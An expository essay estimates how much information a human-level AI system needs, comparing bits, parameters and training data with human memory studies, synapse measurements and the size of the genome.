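# How Large Must a Generally Intelligent System Be? Estimates in Bits and Parameters, and Common Errors in Comparing Models with Their Data

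## What is being counted when a mind or a model is given a size?

A generally intelligent system can do the range of mental work a person can, such as following a conversation, learning a trade and solving an unfamiliar problem. People have been guessing how large such a system must be since the first electronic computers. Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which a judge questions a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart, and cited estimates of the brain's storage from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing favoured the low end, thought most of the storage was probably used for visual impressions, and would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ digits to play the game well, at least against a blind opponent. For comparison, Turing put the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica at 2 × 10⁹ digits. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People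 Remember?*, estimated that a normal adult retains about 10⁹ bits of information from experience. Together, these estimates range from 125 megabytes to 125 terabytes, a millionfold difference.

Much of that spread comes from people counting different things. Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988) compares several of the figures, including the mathematician John von Neumann's 10²⁰ bits, which is far above even Turing's range. Von Neumann counted all the nerve impulses in a brain over a lifetime, which measures signal traffic. Other writers counted synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, found between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ of them, and supposed that each could hold a few bits. Landauer instead worked from how much people could still show they knew after a delay.

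Forecasters care about the answer because it affects their estimates of when such systems will arrive. If the requirement is small, existing computers may already meet it. The answer also helps determine whether these systems could run on hardware that nobody can track, since a government can watch a few large data centres far more easily than millions of home computers.

### Bits, tokens and parameters

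A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, such as a fair coin flip. Eight bits make a byte, which is enough to store one character of plain English.

Entropy extends the measure to options that are not equally likely. It is the average number of bits one needs to record an outcome from a source with known probabilities:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x, and the sum runs over all outcomes. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss, so a good code can record a thousand tosses in about 470 bits instead of 1,000. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no lossless code can do better on average.

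Entropy measures a source, but often we want the size of a single object, such as a book or a trained network. An object's description length is the length in bits of the shortest program or code that reproduces it, and the ideal form of this measure is called Kolmogorov complexity. For example, the number 1267650600228229401496703205376 has 31 digits, but "two to the power of 100" describes it completely. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) points out that no procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. In practice, people therefore use the best compressor they have and treat the length of its output as an upper limit.

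The remaining terms belong to language models, which are neural networks that assign probabilities to the next piece of a text. A parameter is a number in the network that training adjusts, such as the weight given to one input when several are added together. A token is the unit of text the model works in, often a word or a fragment of one. For example, "unhappy" might become "un" and "happy". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens averages 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, up from 3.17 for the previous version. Four bytes per token is therefore a fair rule for plain English.

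Numerical precision is the number of bits a computer uses to write down each parameter. A 2-bit format allows four distinct values and a 16-bit format allows 65,536 patterns. Precision limits how much information a parameter can hold, but the space the parameters need depends on the entropy of their values. In *Float8@2bits*, Putzky, Genzel and colleagues (2026) kept the parameters of existing models in an 8-bit format, rescaled them so that a few values became very common, and then gave the common values short codes. This reduced LLaMA-2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to about 2 bits per parameter. A typical layer still used some 35 distinct values, where an ordinary 2-bit format would have allowed four.

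Prediction loss is a model's average surprise per token of real text. If the model gave probability 1/8 to the token that came next, its surprise at that token is −log₂(1/8), or 3 bits. Papers often state the loss in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits) or as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. Putzky and colleagues list perplexities of 5.84 on Wikipedia articles and 8.43 on general web pages for LLaMA-3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. These convert to about 2.5 and 3.1 bits per token.

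Losses per token are comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way. On the same web pages, LLaMA-2 7B has a lower loss per token than its successor, 2.8 bits (a perplexity of 6.98) against 3.1, but its tokens are shorter. Per character, using Meta's average token lengths, its loss is higher, at roughly 0.88 bits against 0.78.

Loss matters for questions of size because prediction and compression are the same task. Arithmetic coding turns a model's probabilities into a code that uses almost exactly −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p. A model with a loss of 2.5 bits per token can therefore compress text to 2.5 bits per token, and anyone with a copy of the model can recover the text exactly.

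### Five quantities in one unit

All of the following come in bits or bytes, which is why people so readily divide one by another.

The raw size of a dataset is the space its files occupy, which depends heavily on format. A novel stored as scanned pages can take hundreds of times the space of the same novel stored as text.

The information content of a dataset is its entropy or, for one particular dataset, its description length. Adding a second copy of the novel doubles the raw size but barely changes the information content. Model developers act on this difference. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes filtering out poor machine translations and the output of weaker models before training, reasoning that such text mostly repeats what the dataset already contains.

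Learned information is what a system has taken from experience and still holds. Morris and colleagues define it as a difference:

mem(X, Θ) = H(X) − H(X | Θ)

The first term is the number of bits needed to record the data X from scratch, and the second is the number still needed by someone who has the trained model Θ. Suppose a telephone directory takes 10 million bits to record, but only 3 million given a network trained on it. The network then holds 7 million bits about the directory. For ordinary prose, part of the reduction may come from having learned this particular text and part from having learned English. Morris and colleagues separate the two parts, but both count as learned information.

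Storage capacity is the most information a system could hold, formally the largest value of mem over every dataset one might train on. A network of 100 billion parameters trained on a single sentence has an enormous capacity but has learned only that sentence. Morris and colleagues found that a network trained for long enough on random data holds approximately as much as its capacity or the information in the data, whichever is smaller. Landauer also distinguished between capacity and stored information in people, and speculated that they retrieve facts so flexibly because the brain's hardware capacity far exceeds what it has to store.

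Working size is the memory a system needs to run at a useful speed. A commenter on the online essay *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* gives the example of processing an image from the eye. The same small program serves every patch of the image, so one copy contains all the information, but a machine that processes every patch at once needs a copy beside each processor.

Language models also need another kind of working memory, a cache of intermediate results for the text they have already processed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the main part of this cache takes 890 bytes per token, or 890 megabytes for a text of a million tokens. The company's first model needed 437 times as much per token, or about 390 gigabytes for the same text. This reduction came from engineering and does not indicate how much either model knows. Speed is a separate requirement. Open Philanthropy's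 report on the computing power of the brain measured arithmetic operations per second and noted that real tasks need memory too.

### One model measured several ways

A model with 8 billion parameters might be trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At four bytes a token, the text comes to 60 terabytes. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a real dataset of that length, takes up 44 terabytes of disk, or just under three bytes a token, which is consistent with light compression. If each token is instead stored as its number in a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, it takes 17 bits, and the total falls to 32 terabytes.

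A strong compressor does much better. At 2.5 bits a token,

15 × 10¹² × 2.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹² bytes,

or about 5 terabytes. The rate is the one for Wikipedia articles; at the 3.1 bits measured on web pages the total would be nearer 6, and a training set that includes computer code and other languages will have a rate of its own. The unpacker also needs a copy of the model, but a few gigabytes make no difference at this scale.

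The size of a model file is simpler to calculate. Eight billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, or 32 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Putzky and colleagues list LLaMA-3.1 8B at 15.0 gibibytes in 16-bit form, which is 16.1 gigabytes in decimal units.

| How one measures the text | Size of the text | Ratio to a 16 GB model | Ratio to a 32 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, 4 bytes a token | 60 TB | 3,750 | 1,875 |
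| Token numbers, 17 bits a token | 32 TB | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Compressed, 2.5 bits a token | 4.7 TB | 290 | 150 |

So the same model and the same text give a ratio of either 150 or 3,750, a factor of about 25 apart, with no arithmetic error in either.

Some good papers mix these measures. Morris and colleagues introduce their subject with this model and dataset, and give their sizes on disk as around 32 gigabytes and around 7 terabytes. Seven terabytes for 15 trillion tokens is 3.7 bits per token, which is far less than text files take up and about what one would expect after a language model has compressed the text. The 32 gigabytes is the size of the model stored at 32 bits per parameter, although their own experiments show that doubling the precision from 16 bits to 32 adds very little capacity. The resulting ratio, about 220, therefore compares compressed text with an inefficiently stored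 model. It would be more consistent to compare the information in the text with the capacity of the model. At the roughly 3.6 bits per parameter that they measured in small models, the capacity is 3.6 gigabytes and the ratio is about 1,300.

Even if every bit of a 16-gigabyte model file stored something useful, the file could hold only about one three-hundredth of the compressed training text, so the model cannot contain all of that text. How much this loss matters depends on how much of the text's information is structural, meaning that it describes reusable regularities, and how much is chance detail.

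### From bits to an announced size

Most estimates of the size of a human-level system follow one chain of steps. The estimator chooses what the machine must match, perhaps an adult's memory or the brain's synapses, and expresses it as a number of bits, B. Dividing by the number of bits that one parameter can hold, b, gives a number of parameters,

N = B / b,

and the estimator announces N as the size of a mind. With Landauer's 10⁹ bits and 3.6 bits per parameter, N is about 280 million, which is tiny by the standards of current models. With 10¹⁵ bits, the top of Turing's range, it is about 280 trillion.

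The choice of what to match changes the answer by a factor of a million, whereas raising each parameter's capacity from 3.6 bits to a full 16 would lower it only by a factor of between four and five. Turing's estimate, for example, fell below the range others had proposed because he asked what the imitation game requires rather than what the brain contains. He then divided his estimate by the thousand or so digits of code that one person could write in a day, and concluded that about sixty people working for fifty years might finish the program.

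Choosing what to count can also mean assuming the answer. The essay on hardware requirements starts from the guess that part of the brain's cortex mainly stores what a language model of 2022 already stored. Another commenter objected that this comes close to assuming the conclusion, because the hardest part of the problem is working out how much capacity human-level ability requires. The objection is fair, and it applies to any estimate that measures what a person knows and assumes that a machine with room for exactly that much could learn and use it.

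Even a model's parameter count is less definite than it used to be. DeepSeek's model has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in a sparsely accessed lookup memory called Engram. For each token, it uses only 8 billion of the main network's parameters while processing a prompt and 16 billion while writing a reply. The relevant size is therefore 748 billion parameters for estimating storage and 16 billion for estimating the computation per token of output.

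## How many bits does a person remember?

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, defined a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states it can be in. A wheel with three positions has a capacity of about 1.6 bits, and the Manchester computer of the time had about 165,000. Turing guessed, without offering any measurement in support, that 10⁹ bits would be enough for the imitation game, which is about 6,000 times the Manchester computer's capacity.

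Turing proposed building a child machine, something like a new notebook with few instructions and many blank sheets, and educating it instead of having programmers write all of the store's contents by hand. The size of the store then depends on how much the learner takes in and how much of that it keeps. Turing noted that a pupil who learns only from rewards and punishments receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. Thirty-six years later, Landauer tried to measure the flow of information in ordinary human experience.

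### Two bits a second

Landauer worked for a telephone research company and, as Merkle explains, treated memory as a telephone line that carries information from the past to the future. In the experiments Landauer reviewed, people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and took a test minutes or days later. Many tests were multiple-choice, so even a faint memory counted. The experimenters often asked people who had never seen the material the same questions, to find out how much an intelligent person could guess.

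The difference in test scores between people who have read a passage and people who haven't can be converted into bits. Suppose that people who haven't read it answer 60 per cent of true-or-false questions about it correctly, and people who have read it answer 90 per cent correctly. By the entropy formula, the first group lacks 0.97 bits of information per question and the second lacks 0.47, so reading supplied about half a bit per question. This method leaves out any details that readers remember but the questions don't cover.

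For pictures, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, describe a neater method. Landauer imagined that the brain gives each picture a random code of b bits. After studying n pictures, a person sees an old one beside a new one and has to pick the old one. The person goes wrong only if the new picture's code happens to match one already in memory, which has a probability of about n/2ᵇ. Both pictures then look familiar, and a guess fails half the time. If e is the share of wrong answers,

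e ≈ n / 2ᵇ⁺¹, so b ≈ log₂(n / 2e).

The psychologist Roger Shepard ran a test of this kind in 1967. People looked at 612 pictures for about six seconds each and then chose correctly 98 per cent of the time. With n = 612 and e = 0.02, b is 13.9 bits, at the top of Landauer's range of 10 to 14 bits per picture. Dividing by six seconds gives 2.3 bits a second. Merkle reports that the rate was very near two bits a second for every kind of material, whether visual, verbal or musical.

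This method slightly overestimates the number of bits needed. The test requires a person to know which pictures were in the set but not their order, and an unordered list of 612 such codes needs only about 6 bits per picture. An ideal machine could therefore match the subjects' performance by storing one bit a second.

Later evidence suggests a higher estimate. Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008), in *Visual Long-Term Memory Has a Massive Storage Capacity for Object Details*, showed people 2,500 objects for three seconds each. The subjects could then tell an object they had seen from one of a different kind 92 per cent of the time, from another example of the same kind 88 per cent of the time, and from the same object in a different state, such as a cupboard with its door open, 87 per cent of the time. By Landauer's method, the 92 per cent score implies 13.8 bits per object, enough to tell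 about 14,000 objects apart. Mollica and Piantadosi cite a similar study of four- and six-year-olds that gave 10.4 bits.

Brady's subjects saw each object for half as long as Shepard's saw each picture, so the rate doubles to 4.6 bits a second. Even this rate omits some remembered detail, since anyone who remembers whether the cupboard door was open has stored more than a code for "cupboard". After this result, the constant two bits a second looks less like a law of memory, but it still holds as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

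### From a rate to a lifetime

The lifetime sum is short. Sixteen waking hours contain 57,600 seconds, so

2 bits × 57,600 × 365 × 70 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁹ bits,

or about 370 megabytes, before any forgetting.

Landauer used measured rates of loss from very long-term memory as well as rates of input. The simplest way to combine the two is to suppose that a person gains r bits a year and loses a fixed fraction λ of the store each year. After T years the store holds

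M(T) = (r/λ)(1 − e^(−λT)).

Here r, the input rate, is about 42 million bits a year. A loss of 4 per cent a year would bring the total at seventy down to about 10⁹ bits, the figure Landauer reported. The total would already be 800 million bits at thirty-five, and it could never exceed 1.05 billion however long the person lived. The loss rate matters as much as the input rate, but it is harder to measure because few experimenters can wait decades to give a second test.

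According to Mollica and Piantadosi, Landauer also estimated the total from vocabulary, using a dictionary study to estimate how many words Stanford students knew and allowing 30 to 50 bits for the sound of each. They add that all of his estimates converged on the order of 10⁹ bits. Even a vocabulary of 100,000 words at 50 bits each needs only 5 million bits for the sounds, so nearly all of the total would have to be what people know about the words and about the world.

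Landauer seems to have returned to the question later. The psychologist Westbury (2015) recalls a 2002 conference talk in which Landauer estimated a person's word knowledge at 4 × 10⁸ bits, or 50 megabytes. Westbury found this implausibly low and no longer remembered the method. His recollection is weak evidence, but it suggests that Landauer came to think of word knowledge as a large part of everything a person remembers.

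Lawrence Hunter criticized the 1986 figure in detail in *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988), published in the same journal. Landauer made his main point in the title of his reply, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. The figure estimates learned information, not storage capacity, which limits what an engineer can infer from it.

### A language in one and a half megabytes

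Mollica and Piantadosi estimated only what people know of their native language, one level of the language at a time. Like Morris and colleagues, they measured learning as a fall in entropy, here between a beginner and an adult speaker. They intended the results as rough Fermi estimates and gave a range for each.

| Level | Lower bound (bits) | Best guess (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
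| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Sound sequences of words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Frequencies of words | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

The best guess is 12.5 million bits, or about 1.6 megabytes. Over eighteen years, that is about 1,900 bits a day, which would take sixteen minutes to learn at Landauer's rate.

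Word meanings account for 96 per cent of the total. To estimate them, Mollica and Piantadosi pictured each meaning as a small cloud in a space with many dimensions. A child who hears "accordion" for the first time has no idea where in the space it belongs. An adult knows roughly where, but may be unsure whether the word also covers a concertina. The information gained is the shrinkage from the whole space, of width R, to the cloud, of width r. Using distances between nouns in WordNet, an electronic dictionary that links related words, they put this at about one bit per dimension. Earlier work on word meaning suggested 300 dimensions, and they took 40,000 as the number of words and idioms that an adult knows:

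40,000 words × 300 dimensions × 1 bit = 12 million bits.

Mollica and Piantadosi use (N/2) log₂(R/r) for a space of N dimensions, but they define R and r as standard deviations, so the expression should be N log₂(R/r). The correction doubles their best guess for meanings to 24 million bits, which is still within their range.

The other levels are small because they take few bits per word. For frequency, 251 people judged which of two words was more common and got 76.6 per cent right. Mollica and Piantadosi inferred that people sort words into about four frequency groups, which takes two bits per word. They counted every comparison within a group as an error, though a guess would be right half the time. Allowing for guesses leaves about two groups, or one bit per word, which is their lower bound.

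The syntax estimate counts the bits needed to pick out each sentence's correct grammatical structure from all the ways of grouping its words in pairs. Three words can be grouped in two ways, so picking one takes one bit. Eleven words can be grouped in 16,796 ways, which takes about 14 bits. The total is 697 bits for 111 textbook sentences, which linguists chose to span the interesting constructions of English.

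### What the learner knows beforehand

All of these numbers measure a distance from a starting point, and the choice of starting point can move them a long way.

The sounds of words give the clearest example of how the number of bits needed to learn the same material depends on what the learner already knows. A learner who knows only the frequency of each speech sound needs 43 bits to learn an average word. One who also knows which sounds tend to follow which needs 33, and one who knows the statistics of four-sound sequences needs 16. Mollica and Piantadosi extended the trend and settled on 10. Landauer's estimate of 30 to 50 bits fits a learner who knows little about how English words are built.

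The gap is wider for meanings. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that people are born with their concepts and only have to learn which word goes with each one. Matching 40,000 words to 40,000 innate concepts takes log₂(40,000!), or 553,809 bits, just under 14 bits a word. A learner who also has to acquire the meanings needs 300 bits a word. The table's lower bound therefore assumes that children are born with concepts, and its best guess, which is 22 times larger, assumes that they learn them.

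The 697-bit estimate for syntax depends most heavily on what the learner already knows. Mollica and Piantadosi assume a learner who knows that sentences divide into nested pairs, then count the bits needed to determine the structure of 111 particular sentences. Their figure measures knowledge of English grammar only if a learner who parses those sentences correctly will also parse new ones correctly, and that ability to generalise is itself substantial prior knowledge. They also acknowledge that a child needs powerful machinery to learn syntax, because 697 bits is enough to specify one system among about 10²¹⁰, and the child has to search a space of that size.

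Landauer's rate of two bits a second measures what experience adds to a mind that already has a language and common sense, because comparing readers with non-readers removes whatever an ordinary adult could have guessed. Extending that rate back to birth is a large assumption. A baby can guess much less than an adult, so the same minute of experience contains more that is new, but these experiments don't show whether the baby also retains more of it.

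### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) measured the rate at which information passes through a person, whether or not the person remembers it. They took the logarithm of the number of different things someone could have done or perceived in a given time. A fast typist, for example, strikes ten keys a second. Each character conveys only about one bit, rather than the four or five suggested by the number of keys, because English is so predictable. Typists rely on this predictability, which is why they slow down sharply when copying random letters.

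| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 bits | 1 s | 10 |
| Speaking at 160 words a minute | 13 bits | 1 s | 13 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfold | 65 bits | 5.5 s | 11.8 |
| Memorising binary digits (record) | 1,467 bits | 300 s | 5 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards (record) | 226 bits | 12.74 s | 18 |

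The rates agree surprisingly well for such different tasks, partly because most of the people measured were experts performing at the human limit. Over Landauer's seventy years of sixteen-hour days, ten bits a second comes to 1.5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 1.8 gigabytes, five times the total at two bits a second. The two results are compatible because people can forget what they take in. A memory champion, for example, can hold the order of a pack of cards for five minutes and lose it by the next day.

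Zheng and Meister use the rate to set an upper limit on how much a person could learn. Someone who took in ten bits a second, day and night, for a hundred years would receive 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. They describe this person as learning at the pace of a card-memory champion, but the champion took in 18 bits a second, which would raise the limit to 7 gigabytes. Both limits are far below the 50 terabytes they get from counting synapses.

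People may absorb a great deal without noticing. The eyes gather more than a billion bits a second, and some of that could shape the brain in ways that no test detects. Zheng and Meister concede that nobody can rule this out in general, because the only way to find out what an animal has learned is to watch its behaviour, which conveys information slowly. But they describe one case in which the amount can be estimated. Experimenters raised kittens among vertical stripes, and the wiring of the kittens' visual cortex changed. The kittens saw edges within a range of 40 degrees instead of the full 360, and log₂(360/40) is about 3 bits. On this account, such lessons take few bits because the same statistics hold everywhere in the visual field, so the brain has to learn them only once.

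The reply works for stripes, but it is less convincing for vision as a whole. Three bits is the saving in describing each edge the kitten sees, not the length of a description of its rewired cortex. Orientation is also about the simplest thing to learn from an image, far simpler than faces, handwriting or the look of ice on a road. Zheng and Meister point out that convolutional networks, which are used for image recognition, need few parameters because they reuse one small set across the whole picture. But ResNet-50, a standard network of this type, still has about 25 million. Not all of those parameters need hold as much information as they could, but the total for learned perception could easily be millions of bits.

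### Skills that no test asks about

The gap in these estimates includes motor skills as well as perception. Landauer's subjects recognised pictures and answered questions, which did not test skills such as catching a ball. Merkle gives learning to ride a bicycle as an example of what Landauer did not measure. Zheng and Meister deliberately treat the force and timing of a typist's keystrokes as noise, which is reasonable for measuring the typed text. But the typist spent months learning to move ten fingers at that speed, and the figure of ten bits a second does not count that learning.

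It is hard to say how large the missing part is, because nobody has shown how much the brain keeps of what a person sees and feels while practicing. If people learned only from success or failure, the missing part could be small, since practice takes time and feedback comes slowly. By Turing's limit on teaching by reward, a thousand throws at a target, each scored as a hit or a miss, supply at most a thousand bits. But the thrower also sees and feels the ball's whole flight, which could supply many more. Much of this may not matter for a system that only has to converse, as Turing supposed in setting visual impressions aside, but it matters a great deal for one that has to do a plumber's job.

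Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of 1.6 megabytes also leaves out some parts of language, including tone of voice, the accents of particular speakers, the conventions of conversation, and knowledge of which words are likely to come next. Language models learn to predict the next word in training, so the estimate should not be read as the size of a language model that knows English. The estimate also excludes facts. A person who knows what "Paris" means in Mollica and Piantadosi's sense can place it among the cities but may know nothing of its history.

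### A memory estimate as a target for AI

Matt Mahoney, a data compression researcher, gave the 10⁹ figure a practical use. His Large Text Compression Benchmark, begun in 2006, ranks programs by the compressed size of the first gigabyte of a copy of English Wikipedia plus the size of the decompression program. In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney argued that compressing text well is a test of intelligence, because a program that could predict human conversation as well as people do could also choose the reply a person would give, and so play Turing's imitation game.

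The file's size was based on an estimate of human memory. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit per character, so a gigabyte of text holds roughly 10⁹ bits, the amount that Landauer thought an adult remembers. A gigabyte is also about as much language as a young adult has encountered. Two hours of speech a day at 160 words a minute, with six characters to a word, adds up to 0.84 gigabytes in twenty years.

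The match is weaker than it looks because the two figures measure different things. The file's 10⁹ bits are the information content of a text, including every misspelling and formatting mark, while the 10⁹ bits in Landauer's estimate are what people retain from everything they see and hear. A compressor has to reproduce every character, so much of its score depends on details that a person would never store. By 2024 the best programs had compressed the file to less than 110 megabytes, or under 0.9 bits per character, which is below Shannon's figure, but they had nowhere near the conversational ability that the benchmark was meant to encourage.

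## What do synapse counts and the genome say about the size a machine needs?

Memory tests measure how much people have retained from experience. Neuroscientists have also tried to estimate how much the brain can store, usually by multiplying its number of synapses by the number of bits each one can hold. Open Philanthropy puts the number of synapses at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. For a long time people had to guess the number of bits per synapse, and many assumed one, as for a switch that is either on or off.

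### The capacity of a synapse

Learning changes how strongly a synapse passes signals from one nerve cell to the next. Stronger synapses are larger. Many synapses sit on spines, tiny bulbs on the branches of the receiving cell, and the volume of a spine's head closely tracks the strength of its synapse. The number of distinct strengths a synapse can have therefore depends on how precisely the brain sets the spine's size.

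Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured this precision in the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. From electron-microscope images, they reconstructed a block of tissue six thousandths of a millimetre across that contained 449 synapses. Occasionally one incoming fibre made two synapses on the same branch of the same cell. Both had received the same signals, so any difference in size had to come from noise. Across 17 such pairs from three rats, the typical standard deviation within a pair was only 8.3 per cent of the mean.

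The largest spine heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues counted two sizes as distinct if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69 per cent of the time, which requires each size to be about 1.17 times the one below. The number of sizes that fit in the range is

N = log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26,

and log₂ 26 is 4.7 bits.

*Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) sorted spines from the same reconstructed block into bins and found 24 distinct sizes. The entropy was 4.1 bits, below the maximum of 4.6, because some sizes were more common than others. The two results agree well, but they come from one small piece of tissue. *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2022) used the same approach elsewhere and reported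 that the capacity differs between regions of the hippocampus and changes after intense activity causes lasting strengthening of synapses.

Applied to the whole human brain, these measurements give

The low estimate is 10¹⁴ × 4.1 ÷ 8 bytes, or about 51 terabytes, and the high estimate is 10¹⁵ × 4.7 ÷ 8 bytes, or about 590 terabytes.

This calculation treats every distinguishable size as stored information, but some evidence from the cortex suggests that much of the variation has nothing to do with learning. Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, mapped 1,960 synapses between 334 cells of one type in a mouse's visual cortex. In 160 cases, one cell made exactly two synapses on another. The sizes fitted a model with a two-valued part (small or large) and a continuous part. The two synapses of a pair tended to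 agree in the two-valued part but not the continuous part.

If shared activity sets only the part of a synapse's size that agrees between paired synapses, the size holds at most one learned bit. About 23 per cent of the synapses were in the large state, so the entropy formula gives 0.78 bits each, and the total for the brain falls to between 10 and 100 terabytes. It is too early to prefer this figure, because the two-valued pattern disappeared when Dorkenwald and colleagues included a broader range of cortical synapses, and their tissue came from a different brain region and species than Bartol's. However, Bartol's pairs lay within a few thousandths of a millimetre of each other, so they might match partly because they shared local conditions.

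Multiplying by the number of synapses also assumes that their capacities add up, and in some models they do not. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* analyses learners that continually store new patterns in two-state synapses. Once such a learner has many synapses, the information it stores grows only with the square root of their number, so a hundred times as many synapses hold ten times as much. Noise also makes the stored information hard to retrieve. Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse that releases its chemical signal for one impulse in ten needs about 1,300 impulses to average its noise down to the precision they measured.

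### Information in the wiring

A synapse can also store information by its location. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* separates this information from what the synapse stores in its strength. A synapse that can take any of s strengths stores at most log₂ s bits in its strength, and one that could have grown onto any of m cells stores at most log₂ m bits in its location. With 26 possible strengths and 10,000 possible cells, the limits are 4.7 bits for strength and 13.3 bits for location.

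*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a list of the connections in the whole cortex would take about 260 terabytes. That corresponds to about 46 trillion synapses at 45 bits each, not including the strength of each synapse.

But a complete wiring list describes one particular brain, and much of that description may be chance detail. If a fibre had grown onto a neighbouring cell instead, the list would be just as long and the person might know exactly the same things. The 260 terabytes are therefore the length of a wiring description, which can be far more than the learned information in it. The theory needed to separate the two is young. According to *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026), there is a well-established theory of information in nerve-cell firing but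 no framework for information in the connections themselves. The paper develops one for simple memory networks.

### Von Neumann's 10²⁰ bits

John von Neumann's much larger estimate came from signals instead of synapses. Von Neumann supposed that each of 10¹⁰ nerve cells receives about 14 distinct impressions a second, worth one bit each, and that a lifetime lasts sixty years, or about 2 × 10⁹ seconds:

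14 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10⁹ = 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits,

or 35 million terabytes. To turn this traffic into a memory requirement, von Neumann assumed that the nervous system never truly erases an impression. Spread over 10¹⁵ synapses, the total comes to 280,000 bits per synapse, some 60,000 times what Bartol and colleagues measured. The sum also counts every cell's impressions as new information, although neighbouring cells often respond to the same thing.

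### Why a synapse is not a parameter

A parameter is not equivalent to a synapse when a computer uses it for many connections, though people often equate the two because both are adjustable connection strengths. An animal needs to recognise an edge wherever it appears, but a nerve cell that responds to the left of the visual field cannot use the synapses of one that responds to the right. The brain therefore builds similar circuits for different parts of the visual field, whereas a convolutional network uses the same detector at every position, a technique called weight sharing.

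ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters, shows how much this saves. Its first layer has 64 detectors, each covering a patch of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, so the layer needs 64 × 7 × 7 × 3 = 9,408 weights. The network applies these detectors at 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions. If each position had its own copy of the weights, this layer alone would need 118 million, more than four times as many as the whole network has. The full network performs about 3.8 billion multiplications per image. A brain would need a separate connection for each one, or about 150 connections for every parameter ResNet-50 stores.

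Dividing the whole brain's synapse count by 150 would be a mistake, because weight sharing is a strong reason to discount the synapses used for early vision but a weaker reason to discount the rest. Open Philanthropy estimates that the visual cortex contains 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons. Its share of the synapses may be larger, but removing every duplicate there might still leave most of the brain's synapses in the count. Other regions also have repetitive layouts, but circuits with the same layout can store different things. Memories of particular people and places, for example, have no obvious repetition to remove.

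### An example of a sufficient size

If a brain's capacity is 51 terabytes, a network storing 3.6 bits per parameter would need about 114 trillion parameters to match it, some 150 times the 748 billion in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Does it follow that a smaller network could not match a person?

The brain's synapse count does not show how large a machine needs to be, because the brain is only one example of a system with human abilities. Open Philanthropy compares this to planning a bridge with only one existing bridge to study. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough for such a bridge, but a better design might use far fewer. The brain also had to fit inside a skull, run on little energy and grow from a single cell, and evolution could never discard the design and start again. Any of these constraints could have led to more synapses than the task needs.

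A brain's capacity is sufficient for a machine only if the machine has the right program, which may be very hard to find. The brain may also store some information outside its synapses, for example in the properties of whole cells, and a synapse count would miss it. With those reservations, the synapse count is useful as a generous estimate of how much capacity is enough, but it cannot serve as a minimum.

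### What 775 megabytes can bound

The genome offers a much smaller number. Human DNA is a sequence of about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each takes one of four values, which requires two bits:

3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 ÷ 8 = 775 million bytes.

Most cells carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies are nearly identical. Dynomight, in *How Much Information is in DNA?* (2025), reports that the best general compression methods shrink a single copy by about 25 per cent, to roughly 580 megabytes. Methods that store only the differences from a reference genome shrink it by more than 99 per cent, but they are no use here because the reference contains everything that people have in common, including whatever makes them able to learn.

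The size of the genome limits how much information about building a brain can pass from parent to child through DNA. That information includes the learning system and any innate abilities, but not what an adult has learned. A newborn cannot read, for example, even though it already has the genome it will have as an adult.

Shuvaev and colleagues note that the roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a complete table of which ones connect takes about 90,000 bits, well within the 200 million its genome can hold. They estimate that the connections of the human cortex need at least 10¹⁵ bits, about 160,000 times what the human genome can hold. The human genome must therefore contain rules for wiring and leave the details to growth and experience. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size.

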